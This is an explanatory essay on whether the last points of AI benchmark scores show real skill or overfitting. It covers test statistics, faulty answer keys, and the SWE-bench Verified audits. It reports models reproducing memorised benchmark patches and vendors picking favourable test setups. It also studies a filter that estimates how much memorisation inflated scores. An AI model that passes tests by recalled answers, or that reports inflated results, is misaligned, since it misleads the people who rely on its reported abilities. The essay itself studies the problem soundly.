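# Do the last percentages of AI task reliability measure competence or narrow overfitting?

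## What is being claimed when an AI system scores 99%?

Developers report the progress of AI systems mostly as scores on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare systems on the same work. For instance, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems. A program is automatically scored as correct if it passes a set of unit tests, which are short checks that run it and compare its output with the expected one. A score of 99% means that the system got 99 of every 100 of a benchmark's tasks right under its scoring rule. Buyers and commentators usually also take it to mean that the system will do equally well on new tasks of the same kind.

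Vendors now advertise scores close to 100%, so it matters in practice how far the last few points support the wider reading. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reported 98.7% on Tau2-bench Telecom, up from 95.6% for the preceding model, GPT‑5.1. The benchmark is a set of customer-support tasks in which a model operates software tools while it talks with a simulated customer. OpenAI took the new score as evidence that the model could "reliably use tools across long, multi-turn tasks". In November 2026, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, a foundation that publishes puzzle benchmarks, showed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 and 99.09% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on ARC-AGI-3, where a system has to work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games by playing them. A rise from 95% to 99% may come from skill that holds on inputs nobody planned for, or from a closer fit to the inputs the testers expected.

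### Test sets and held-out data

A model learns by adjusting a very large number of internal values until its outputs match a set of examples, called the training data. Success on those examples proves little, because a system that had only memorized them would also succeed. Developers therefore set aside other cases, called held-out data, and score the finished system on them. The held-out cases used for the final score are called the test set.

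The arrangement works only while the test set stays out of training. Contamination is the presence of test items, their answers or close variants in a model's training data. It is hard to rule out when a benchmark is public and models train on text from the public internet. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the foundation reports top scores only on private or semi-private task sets, to reduce both contamination and overfitting, which is a gain on the test that does not carry over to other cases of the same task.

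### Reliability and nines

Reliability is the probability that a system does a task correctly under stated conditions of use. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the word more broadly, to include how consistently a system behaves from run to run, how well it copes with changed conditions, whether it can tell when it is likely to fail, and how much harm its failures do. A single benchmark percentage measures at most the narrower sense, and only under the conditions of the test.

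Engineers count high reliability in nines, so 90% is one nine, 99% is two, and 99.9% is three. Each added nine cuts failures tenfold. Google's *Embracing Risk*, a chapter on how the company runs its online services, gives the example of a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day and can fail on up to 250 of them while meeting a 99.99% target. Going from 95% to 99.5%, a gain of 4.5 percentage points, also adds a full nine because it cuts failures from 50 per thousand to 5. By the same measure, GPT‑5.2's improvement on the Telecom tasks, from 4.4% failures to 1.3%, is about half a nine.

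The best-known claim about how much effort such steps take comes from Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Karpathy recalled a faultless ride in a Waymo car around 2014, a decade before driverless cars were carrying the public in any number. He explained the delay as a "march of nines", in which a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only the first nine and "every single nine is the same amount of work". Each further nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. Moving from 90% to 99% removes 90 failures per thousand attempts, while moving from 99% to 99.9% removes nine. If Karpathy is right that both steps take the same work, each failure removed in the second step takes ten times as much work as each one removed in the first.

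This is a practitioner's observation, for which Karpathy offered no data. He put the progress made during his five years at Tesla at "maybe three nines or two nines". Google's engineers, writing about a different kind of system, describe costs that rise more steeply, where one improvement in reliability "may cost 100x more than the previous increment". Their costs include spare machines and postponed features, so the two accounts do not directly contradict each other, but there is no reason to expect the relationship between work and nines to be the same everywhere.

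The claim also does not establish what the work achieves. Karpathy spoke of a product meeting reality and of "different pockets of behavior that need patching". A long series of patches might add up to general driving skill, or it might produce a car that handles the patched situations and little else. Patel raised a version of this point in the interview. He suggested that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which large models now bring with them, so applying them to a new field of work should be like taking a finished car to a new city. Karpathy was not convinced, replying that the models still have many gaps and that it is unclear how much of this general understanding comes without further work. They disagree about how far skill learned in one place carries over to unrehearsed situations, which cannot be determined from the amount of work a nine takes.

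### Repeated tries and long tasks

A percentage also depends on how many attempts the system gets. Programmers had long used pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, for code, where a unit test can pick out the successful attempt. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), the forerunner of the Telecom test, proposed pass^k, the probability that all k attempts succeed. It is meant for work such as customer service, where each customer gets one attempt and a company handles the same request again and again.

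A system that solves a task 90% of the time can score either 99.999% or 59% over five independent tries, depending on the metric. Pass@5 is the chance that at least one try succeeds, which is 1 − 0.1^5, or 99.999%. Pass^5 is the chance that all five succeed, which is 0.9^5, or about 59%.

To estimate the stricter measure, testers run each task n times and count c successes. The estimate for that task is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes, or C(c,k)/C(n,k) in the notation for combinations, and they then average over the tasks. The averaging matters. Suppose that a system solves nine tasks out of ten every time and the tenth never. Its average is again 90%, but now pass@5 and pass^5 are both 90% as well. Failures that always fall on the same tasks point to a missing skill, or to a faulty task. Failures scattered over all the tasks point to unsteadiness. *SEATauBench*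 (2026), which adapts this family of tests to Southeast Asian languages, separates the two by dividing pass^3 by the single-try success rate. The ratio is 0.81 in the scattered case and 1 in the fixed one. (Whether high scorers also succeed when a tester rewords the request is a further matter.)

Long tasks make small failure rates expensive. If a task has n steps, each succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one error spoils the result, then the whole task succeeds with probability p multiplied by itself n times. Nikhil Mungel, an engineer writing in VentureBeat, applies this formula to office workflows of ten steps. Carried further, it gives these chances of finishing without an error:

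| Success per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 8% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 90% | 61% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 95% | 78% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 95% | 90% |

A system that gets each step right 99% of the time fails a 50-step job about two times in five. At 95%, it fails about nine times in ten. A few points near the top of a test can therefore decide whether a system is usable, which is why vendors work so hard for them.

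Real steps are seldom independent, as Mungel warns. A broken login service can make many of them fail at once. In the extreme case, if all of a 99% system's errors fall in the same 1% of runs, the whole job succeeds 99% of the time rather than 61%. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes will also succeed more often than the formula predicts. The table shows how quickly errors can compound, but finding a given system's actual success rate requires running whole tasks.

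### Competence and three ways to miss it

Competence is the skill to succeed across the range of conditions a task can present, including unrehearsed ones. A test score can rise without competence in at least three ways, and one τ-bench task can illustrate the differences between them. In this task, a simulated customer wants to return a $54.04 water bottle, and the agent has to find the order, follow the shop's rules and state the refund.

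Memorisation is overfitting in which the system recalls particular test items or their answers. If this task had leaked into the training data, a model might answer "$54.04" because it had stored the figure. If the price in the database then changed, the stored answer would be wrong, but a competent agent would look up the new price and answer correctly.

Adaptive overfitting happens when developers repeatedly choose changes by their score on one test set, even if no test item leaks. They might write two hundred versions of the agent's instructions, run each on the same 115 retail tasks and keep the best. Part of the winner's lead will come from competence and would persist on 115 new tasks, but the rest will be luck with the original tasks and would disappear. On a set this small, the difference between 95% and 99% is four or five tasks, so a little luck can noticeably change the score.

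Narrow tuning means training or engineering a system for the inputs its developers expect in the evaluation. Here they might generate thousands of practice conversations about returns and exchanges, in the style of the test. In his December 2025 post *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy wrote that "training on the test set is a new art form". By his account, a program can usually check benchmark answers, so benchmarks are well suited to reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earned a correct mark. Teams therefore build training environments close to the benchmarks, producing sharp, narrow gains in the abilities the benchmarks test.

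Narrow tuning is hard to judge because it isn't necessarily overfitting. People also learn a trade by practising its common cases. An agent that has worked through thousands of product returns may have learned how returns work. If so, it will cope with a shop whose rules it has never seen. But it may have learned only the details of one invented shop. The training and the score look much the same in both cases.

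### Whose conditions?

Reliability is defined for stated conditions of use, which can differ from the conditions of the test. A system's operational profile lists the kinds of input it receives in use and how often each occurs. Distribution shift is a difference between that mix of inputs and the mix the system was built or tested on. For example, a support agent may score 99% on polite, complete requests and then be deployed to customers who change their minds halfway or ask for three things at once. The score is still correct for the requests in the test, but those differ from the ones the agent now receives.

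The score often comes from a vendor-chosen evaluation, a test in which the system's seller picked the tasks, metric, exclusions or set-up. In its notes to the GPT‑5.2 results, OpenAI disclosed that it added a short helpful instruction to the Telecom prompt and left out the Airline tasks because it considered their answer grading to be of lower quality. The announcement's text gave the 98.7% for Telecom, while the appendix also listed 82.0% for Retail. Each choice may have a good reason, but together they mean that the headline number comes from the most favourable of three related tests.

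The test set-up alone can change a score substantially. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best results for a single model on the same unpublished games. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% with software that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories, and OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports this second figure. ARC Prize treats both results as legitimate. The first shows how models compare through one plain interface, and the second shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it. The gap shows that "99.9% reliable" is incomplete without the test conditions, but it is not evidence of overfitting.

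### Two rival predictions

Suppose a company tunes a support agent from 95% to 99.5% on its test, cutting failures from 50 per thousand cases to 5. To learn how much of the gain is competence and how much is overfitting, testers need two kinds of new cases. They need fresh cases written to the same specification as the test, and altered cases with different products, a changed rule or an unusual customer. They also need to run the old version on both kinds, because altered cases may be harder for any system. Say the old version fails on 80 altered cases per thousand.

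If the gain is competence, the failure rate should also drop on fresh and altered cases, by roughly the same factor, so the tuned agent should fail on roughly 8 altered cases per thousand. If the gain is overfitting, the agent improves only on cases like those tested and still fails on about 80 altered cases per thousand. Fresh cases alone cannot always distinguish the two. They expose memorised answers and lucky selection, since neither helps with a new item, but an agent tuned to the recipe may pass every fresh case written to that recipe, in which case only the altered cases would reveal the overfitting.

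Most real gains may be mixtures of competence and overfitting. If the tuned agent had failed on 40 altered cases per thousand, the tuning would have removed 90% of the failures on the test and half of those elsewhere, and both camps could cite the result as support. A single round of tuning can include many repairs, some of which teach a general rule while others cover one phrase. *AI in 2025*, a review essay, describes the whole field's apparent progress as "an unknown mixture" of real general capability, hidden contamination and tuning to small sets of examples. The proportions can differ between systems, and from one percentage point of the score to the next.

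## How many trials does it take to show 99.9% reliability?

The comparison of fresh and altered cases depends on failure rates, such as 80 and 8 per thousand, which testers must estimate by counting failures in a limited number of trials. When reliability is close to 100%, they often see zero or one failures, which is compatible with a wide range of true rates.

### Zero failures in n trials

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would give the observed result a probability of 5% or less, so the 95% upper bound on p after n trials without a failure satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. Because ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small, the upper bound is about 3/n. This result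 is called the rule of three, and Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits its formal version to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983).

A perfect score on 200 items is compatible with a failure rate as high as 1.5%. On the 115 retail tasks of τ-bench, the failure rate could be as high as 2.6%. To support a claim of 99.9% reliability, testers need about 3,000 trials with no failures, or about 4,750 in total if one fails.

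| Reliability claimed | Trials needed with no failures | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 95 |
| 99% | 300 | 475 |
| 99.5% | 600 | 950 |
| 99.9% | 3,000 | 4,750 |
| 99.99% | 30,000 | 47,500 |

Passing such a test is harder than it appears from the table. A system with a true reliability of exactly 99.9% has only a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure. At 99.99%, the chance is 74%. To have a good chance of demonstrating 99.9% reliability with a failure-free run, a vendor therefore needs a system whose true reliability is close to 99.99%.

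Some recent AI papers use this arithmetic. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) describes a system that translates ordinary language into a formal language for engineering designs, revising its output until a checker finds no errors. The system succeeded on all 604 test cases, so the paper puts the failure rate below about 0.5% for cases from the same mixture of four model backends. It makes no claim about arbitrary inputs. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark that counts how often AI agents cause damage, uses the rule to plan its sample size, calling for a few hundred runs per condition to support a claim of damage in fewer than 1% of runs.

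The trials also have to be independent. Running the same 200 tasks 15 times produces 3,000 results, but if the system always passes or always fails a given task, the repeats add no information about how it will perform on new tasks.

Kaur's calculations show how quickly a test with no failures becomes weaker evidence as the failure rates being compared get smaller. They assume 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, a set that safety testers use to try to draw harmful output from a model. If the two possible rates of harmful output are 1% and 0.5%, seeing no harmful output cuts the odds on the higher rate by a factor of about 14. If the possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it cuts those odds by less than a quarter. A perfect score on a few hundred items is therefore good evidence about whether a model is 99% reliable, but very weak evidence about whether it is 99.9% reliable.

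### Telling 99% from 99.5%

Comparing two systems usually takes more data, because both failure rates are uncertain. Testers commonly aim for 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists, while accepting a 5% chance of reporting one that does not. For failure rates p₁ and p₂, the standard approximation for the number of cases per system is

n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

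The constant is (1.96 + 0.842)², which combines the normal-curve values for the 5% and 80% standards. For failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, the formula gives about 4,700 cases per system. Distinguishing 95% reliability from 99% takes about 280 cases per system, and distinguishing 99.9% from 99.95% takes about 47,000.

Testing both systems on the same cases can reduce the number of trials needed. McNemar's test then compares them using only the cases where one succeeded and the other failed. *ANI-Gamut* uses this test, replaying identical faults under each condition. If the 99.5% system never fails where the 99% system succeeds, about 1,600 shared cases are enough. If the two systems' failures are unrelated, pairing barely reduces the number of trials.

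Testers need far fewer trials to check a large gain for overfitting, by seeing whether it carries over to altered cases, than to establish that the agent is 99.9% reliable. For the support agent, the same formula gives about 125 altered cases per version to detect a fall from 80 failures per thousand to 8, and about 550 to detect a fall from 80 to 40.

### The limits of testing for very high reliability

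Engineers of safety-critical software studied this problem decades before language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered control software whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must be no more than one in a billion. They first treated it as a black box, running it under realistic conditions and recording only whether it failed. Software that just meets this requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10 billion hours. Testers running one copy would wait on average more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, or 114 years if they ran 10,000 copies at once.

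Developers hoped to shorten the wait with reliability growth models, which fit a trend to the failure rate as programmers remove bugs and extrapolate it. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.077% with six removed. On the fitted trend, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and they would have to run the program for about 340,000 years to find the last one.

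They allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Most AI tasks are closer to this exception than to flight control. A developer can run thousands of support conversations in parallel, and 99.9% success per task is a far weaker requirement than one failure in a billion. At 99.9%, the harder problem is probably finding enough varied cases with trustworthy answers.

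Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that, for an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate, t hours without a failure give only a 50% chance of another t hours without one. By the same reasoning, an AI agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without error has about an even chance of completing the next 3,000 without error.

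They also supply some of the data missing from Karpathy's "march of nines". In tests of a command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose 3.7-fold between the 40th and the 130th failure, while total test time rose almost twelvefold. Their explanation is that testers meet the most frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them gains less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Test time rose more steeply than it would if each nine took equal work, as Karpathy says, although test time is only part of the work.

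A fix can also introduce a new fault, and they saw no way to gain confidence that it had not except another long run without failure. Developers who retrain a model after each round of failures face the same problem, because successful trials of the old version do not automatically count as evidence for the new one.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stood by their earlier argument but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. They noted that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, and that doubts now concerned the test software and the oracle, the component that decides whether an answer is right. For an AI benchmark, the oracle is often an answer key, and a faulty key can spoil a test of any length.

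Self-driving cars made the statistical argument widely known. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, starts from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to drive that far.

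Real cars will have fatal crashes, which makes the task much larger. Estimating a death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Detecting a 20% improvement on human drivers with 80% power takes more than 11 billion. For more frequent events the distances become practical, with 3.9 million injury-free miles or 1.6 million crash-free miles enough to match the reported human rates. (Driverless cars have since reached the scale of the first figure: Waymo counted 170.7 million miles through December 2025, and Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) gives more than 270 million through June 2026.)

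### Starting from prior evidence

These calculations leave out what testers already knew about the system. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates, which the test results then update. But when testing produces few or no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on the exact shape of the prior, and assessors can rarely justify one shape over another.

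Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, propose conservative Bayesian inference as a way around this. The assessor states only a probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an engineering goal ε, along with a floor below which no such system could go. Many priors fit those statements, and the assessor uses the one least favourable to the claim. For a test without failures, that prior puts probability θ on a failure rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate just above p, the bound that the developer wants to claim. After n clean trials, confidence in the claim is

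θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

Take a claimed failure rate of at most 0.1% and a goal of 0.01%. An assessor who begins 90% sure that the system meets the goal reaches 95% confidence after about 830 clean trials, instead of 3,000. One who begins only 10% sure needs about 5,700. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern for cars that their makers designed to be 100 times safer than human drivers. Matching the human fatality rate takes 69 million clean miles with 90% prior confidence and 476 million with 10%, against Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. (The two kinds of confidence differ in meaning. The Bayesian kind is a probability that the claim is true, and the classical kind describes how often a bad system would pass the test.)

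The number of trials saved depends entirely on the grounds for the 90% confidence. Zhao and colleagues are thinking of a simple safety subsystem, such as one that stops the car, which engineers can verify by established methods. A support agent might have a fixed rule that blocks refunds above the purchase price, but this prevents only one kind of failure. If the developer's confidence comes from an earlier benchmark score, any overfitting in that score carries over into the new claim.

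The method also assumes independent trials and a constant failure rate, and failures sharply increase the distance it requires. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 79 billion miles, while the classical calculation requires about 5 billion. Updates also add to the distance. If the maker releases a new version after the car has completed the 69 million clean miles, an assessor who is 99% sure that it is no worse needs another 19 million clean miles, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million.

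### The mix of cases

Even a large sample gives the wrong failure rate for actual use if it contains the wrong mix of cases. Software engineers guard against this by drawing test cases according to an operational profile, which lists the kinds of use and the probability of each. John Musa of AT&T Bell Labs described a systematic way to develop one in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993). In an example for a telephone service from Musa's slides (1999), one kind of answered voice call has a probability of 0.18, the same call when nobody answers has 0.17, and a fax has 0.15. Testers who draw cases in these proportions get a failure rate that applies to the service's customers.

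A support agent might succeed on 99.9% of routine requests and 60% of unusual ones. If 1% of the test cases are unusual, its expected score is 0.99 × 99.9% + 0.01 × 60%, or 99.5%. If 5% of real requests are unusual, its expected reliability in use is 0.95 × 99.9% + 0.05 × 60%, or 97.9%. The agent is equally good at each kind of request in both settings, but it fails about four times as often in use, on 21 requests per thousand instead of 5.

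Now suppose its developers raise success on unusual requests from 60% to 80%. Failures in use fall by almost half, from 21 per thousand to 11, but the test score rises only from 99.5% to 99.7%, a difference of two items on a 1,000-item test. Detecting the gain at 80% power would take about 15,600 cases per version with the original mix of cases, but only about 80 if testers used only unusual requests. Kaur reaches a similar conclusion about red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke failures: a single trial that makes a bad system fail 90% of the time and a good one 10% of the time can be as informative as thousands of ordinary prompts.

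The same agent shows how competence and overfitting can produce the same near-perfect score. Its 1,000-item test contains ten unusual items, and it fails four of them along with one routine item. One team fixes only those four unusual items, while another teaches the agent to handle every unusual request. Both versions score 99.9%, but in use the patched agent still fails about 21 times per thousand requests, and the other fails about once.

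Testers could expose much of this difference by reporting routine and unusual cases separately, and could then weight the two results by the proportions they expect in use. They would still have to know those proportions and recognise the unusual cases in advance. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that nobody knew how to measure the demands of one environment well enough to predict reliability in another.

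### Benchmarks that no longer separate the top models

Many benchmarks can't rank the best models because their samples are small and the top scores are close together. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text benchmarks in current use. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the benchmark's apparent ceiling. If the scores are indistinguishable but not near the ceiling, they call it stagnated, since the scores may separate as models improve.

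The saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the gap's estimated standard error. The index approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to the uncertainty. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had an index of 0.7 or above, which the paper labels high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were at 0.9 or above.

The count needs some care because the standard error uses the square root of the number of test items, not the number itself. This adjusts for a few enormous benchmarks, but it means a 1,000-item test counts as about 32 items. If the first and fifth models on such a test score 99.5% and 99%, the index is 0.95, or "very high". With all 1,000 items in the formula, it would be 0.19, or "low", even though the gap would still not be statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues report that using the full number leaves the ranking of the benchmarks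 largely intact but keeps only 18% of them in the same category. The ceiling is also just the best score so far, so a benchmark can have a high index when all the leading models do equally badly on it.

Larger test sets had lower saturation, partly because of how saturation is calculated. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although the simple trend with age was not statistically significant. Private test sets did not show lower saturation than public ones, but the sample included only four private sets.

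Models may cluster near the top of a sound benchmark because they have mastered its task, so Akhtar and colleagues do not treat saturation as bad in itself. In slides on the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) call saturation on a benchmark with known validity problems the worst case, because it gives people false confidence that they have settled a question about what models can do. Of the 60 benchmarks, 40 had documented quality problems, ranging from wrong answers to test items leaked into training data.

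## Are the last points of a benchmark skill, faulty answer keys or memorised answers?

Wrong answers in a benchmark's key limit the score a competent system can reach, because the score only measures agreement with the key. If the key is wrong on 5 of 100 questions, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95%. A system that scores 99% must have repeated at least four of the key's mistakes, perhaps because the key was in its training data. Scoring rules can also accept wrong answers, in which case 99% overstates what the system can do.

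These faults matter most at high scores. At a score of 70%, the five bad questions account for at most a sixth of a system's failures. At 95% they could account for all of them, in which case developers who kept removing failures would be fitting the system to the answer key's mistakes.

### Genuine failures among the bad questions

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned fifteen older benchmarks to find out what caused the last failures. The benchmarks test skills such as arithmetic, reading and answering questions about images. Leading models scored so well that researchers had mostly stopped using them, assuming that bad questions explained the remaining errors. The team wanted "platinum" versions, clean enough that a perfect score is possible and every failure is the model's error.

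They took a sample from each of the larger benchmarks, gave every question to several leading models and checked by hand each question where at least one model's answer differed from the key. They corrected the key where it was wrong and the question was sound, and removed questions that contradicted themselves, lacked necessary information or had several reasonable answers. One question removed from GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, mentions ten cattle stalls at the start and twenty at the end. The method misses a bad question whenever every model gives the answer in the key, so the true number of faults may be higher.

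| Benchmark | Questions checked | Faulty questions | Average errors per model before cleaning | After cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVAMP (simple arithmetic) | 300 | 30 | 18.8 | 4.3 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 300 | 27 | 10.1 | 5.2 |
| HotpotQA (reading) | 250 | 90 | 56.2 | 9.9 |
| Winograd (what a pronoun refers to) | 200 | 5 | 16.6 | 15.0 |

Vendrow and colleagues put the error rate in GSM8K at 5% in their introduction, but their detailed count comes to 9%. Bad questions caused more than half of the recorded errors on most of the benchmarks, about half on GSM8K, and only a tenth on the Winograd questions.

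The GSM8K figures also show that a good system can match the answer key on a faulty question. Cleaning up 27 questions removed only about five errors per model, so the models had given the keyed answer to roughly 22 of them. An ambiguous question often has one natural reading, and the models can read it the same way as the person who wrote the key.

The remaining errors were real, and some followed a pattern. One version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was asked how many six-seat buses would carry 66 students from each of 67 classrooms. It correctly divided 4,422 by 6 to get 737, then rounded up to 738 as if there had been a remainder. On newly generated similar problems whose answers were prime numbers, the model made this mistake 20% of the time. Three other models, asked which of two events happened second, named the first event in more than 85% of newly generated questions. A developer who blamed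 the last few points on bad questions would have missed both weaknesses.

These results are for models available in January 2025, so they don't describe the models of late 2026. MadryLab's code repository, *Platinum Benchmarks*, has the cleaned tests and links to a public leaderboard for anyone who wants to measure newer models.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

A bug usually has many correct fixes, which makes software tasks harder to grade than school arithmetic. SWE-bench Verified, one of the most widely used tests of AI programming, has 500 tasks taken from real repairs to twelve open-source Python projects. The model receives the bug report and the code from before the repair, and writes a patch. The patch must pass all the hidden tests that came with the original repair, some of which check that the bug is gone and others that nothing else has broken.

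OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by filtering bad tasks out of a larger set. Three expert reviewers checked each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500, but some bad tasks remained. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a report for the research group Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) examined 40 tasks that none of five leading systems had solved and judged 14 of them invalid. They estimated that 5% to 10% of all tasks in the benchmark are invalid, which would cap an honest score at 90% to 95%.

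OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives a higher figure, reporting serious flaws in 82 of 138 tasks (59.4%). The company selected tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one.

In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct patches that differed from the original in some detail. One task is to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show declared data types in its diagrams. The hidden tests import `get_annotation`, a function that the original fix added but the bug report never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. In 26 more tasks, the tests were too broad and checked behaviour missing from the description. For example, the original fix for one task in SymPy, a mathematics library, solved three problems in one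 function. The tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous flaws.

A task from the web framework Django raised the suspicion that GPT-5.2 had memorised answers. The tests require a new option called `edit_only`, which the task description does not explicitly ask for, yet GPT-5.2 passed. It wrote in its reasoning that Django had "maybe added" the option around version 4.1 or 4.2, which is information from after the repair. GPT-5.2 also solved 30 other tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

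OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark, with 15 turns per task for each model, to look for details the questions had not revealed. Given only a task's ID, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the fix to Django's rule for valid usernames. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word, and GPT-5.2 recalled the exact condition that another fix had added. OpenAI concluded that all three had seen some of the problems and solutions in training, and it stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. It published examples of strong recall without saying how common they were, so this shows that memorisation happened but not how much it raised any model's score.

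### A score above the ceiling

Passing every task except the 82 flawed ones would give a score of 83.6% (418 out of 500). In April 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, averaged over five trials, which is 469.5 tasks per trial. The model therefore passed, on average, at least 51.5 (about 63%) of the flawed tasks, which OpenAI had described as "extremely difficult or impossible".

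This is probably partly because the audit counted hard tasks as impossible. OpenAI picked tasks that o3 had not solved consistently, which can include tasks it solved in some of its 64 runs. A narrow test still accepts a patch that happens to match it. Brand and Denain also called a smaller share of tasks invalid than the audit did (35% against 59.4%), even though they deliberately judged strictly and their tasks were ones no leading system had solved. The two teams evidently used different standards for invalidity. If 50 tasks were invalid, which is Brand and Denain's upper estimate, Mythos Preview would have needed to pass only about 20 of them. At their lower estimate of 25, it would not have needed to pass any.

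The model may also have guessed what the maintainers wanted. An engineer who reads the surrounding code can often predict how the maintainers would name a new function, and `get_annotation` is a plausible name for a function that returns an annotation. Someone repairing the SymPy function might also notice the other two problems. The skill of anticipating such requirements would carry over to an unfamiliar project with clear conventions, but it is different from the skill of fixing the reported bug. Guessing alone would have to succeed on more than six in ten flawed tasks, which seems unlikely for details as arbitrary as `edit_only`.

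Memorisation could supply those details, and other teams have found signs of it throughout the benchmark. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave models a task's ID and revealed its description piece by piece, without giving them access to the code. Human experts judged whether the replies contained specific information that was not in the prompts. They found such recall on more than 65% of the tasks for every model. Each model recalled parts of the actual patch or its tests on more than 18% of the tasks, or at least 90.

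Some apparent recall may be good guessing. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study in which models named the files involved in SWE-bench repairs up to 76% of the time. They also did so up to 53% of the time for projects outside the benchmark, so the gap between the two figures is a better sign of memorisation than the 76% alone.

### Did Mythos Preview remember the answers?

Anthropic knew of OpenAI's findings and tested for memorisation before publishing its score. According to the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, a Claude model acting as auditor compared each patch with the original repair and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. The auditor looked for signs such as copied code where other approaches would have worked, or a distinctive comment. Anthropic instructed it to ignore similarities that any competent programmer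 would produce. A simpler check looked for long overlaps between comments.

Anthropic then recalculated the scores without the suspicious tasks. It removed a task from every model's score if the estimated probability of memorisation exceeded a threshold for any attempt by any of the compared models. No single threshold is clearly right, so Anthropic repeated the calculation with thresholds from 0 to 1. At the reference threshold of 0.7, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks in each of three SWE-bench tests, and Mythos Preview's lead over the older Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The full lead on SWE-bench Verified was 13.1 points, so at least 9.6 remained. The lead also stayed substantial at the other thresholds, apart from noise where very few tasks were left. Anthropic concluded that memorisation does not explain the improvement.

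kmdupr33, the programmer who writes the Philosophical Hacker blog, disputed this with a simulation in *anthropic-error*. It has 500 invented tasks, each with a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9, and an older model that solves about 80% of them. A newer model solves the same tasks plus about half of those the older one failed, which takes it to about 90%, but it solves the extra tasks purely by cheating. The simulated detector raises the memorisation score of each extra task by a random amount between 0.1 and 0.65, up to a maximum of 0.9, so it works, but imperfectly. On the resulting graph, the newer model keeps a lead of about nine points at most thresholds, even though the whole lead comes from cheating.

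The code filters each model by that model's own scores, whereas Anthropic removed each suspicious task for all models at once. When the code drops a task that the newer model solved from memory, the same task can stay in the older model's total as a failure, so the older model remains near 80% and the newer one near 89%. Under Anthropic's rule, the simulated lead would fall from 10 points to about 4.5 at a threshold of 0.7, and to about 1 at 0.3. Anthropic's graph does not show such a large drop.

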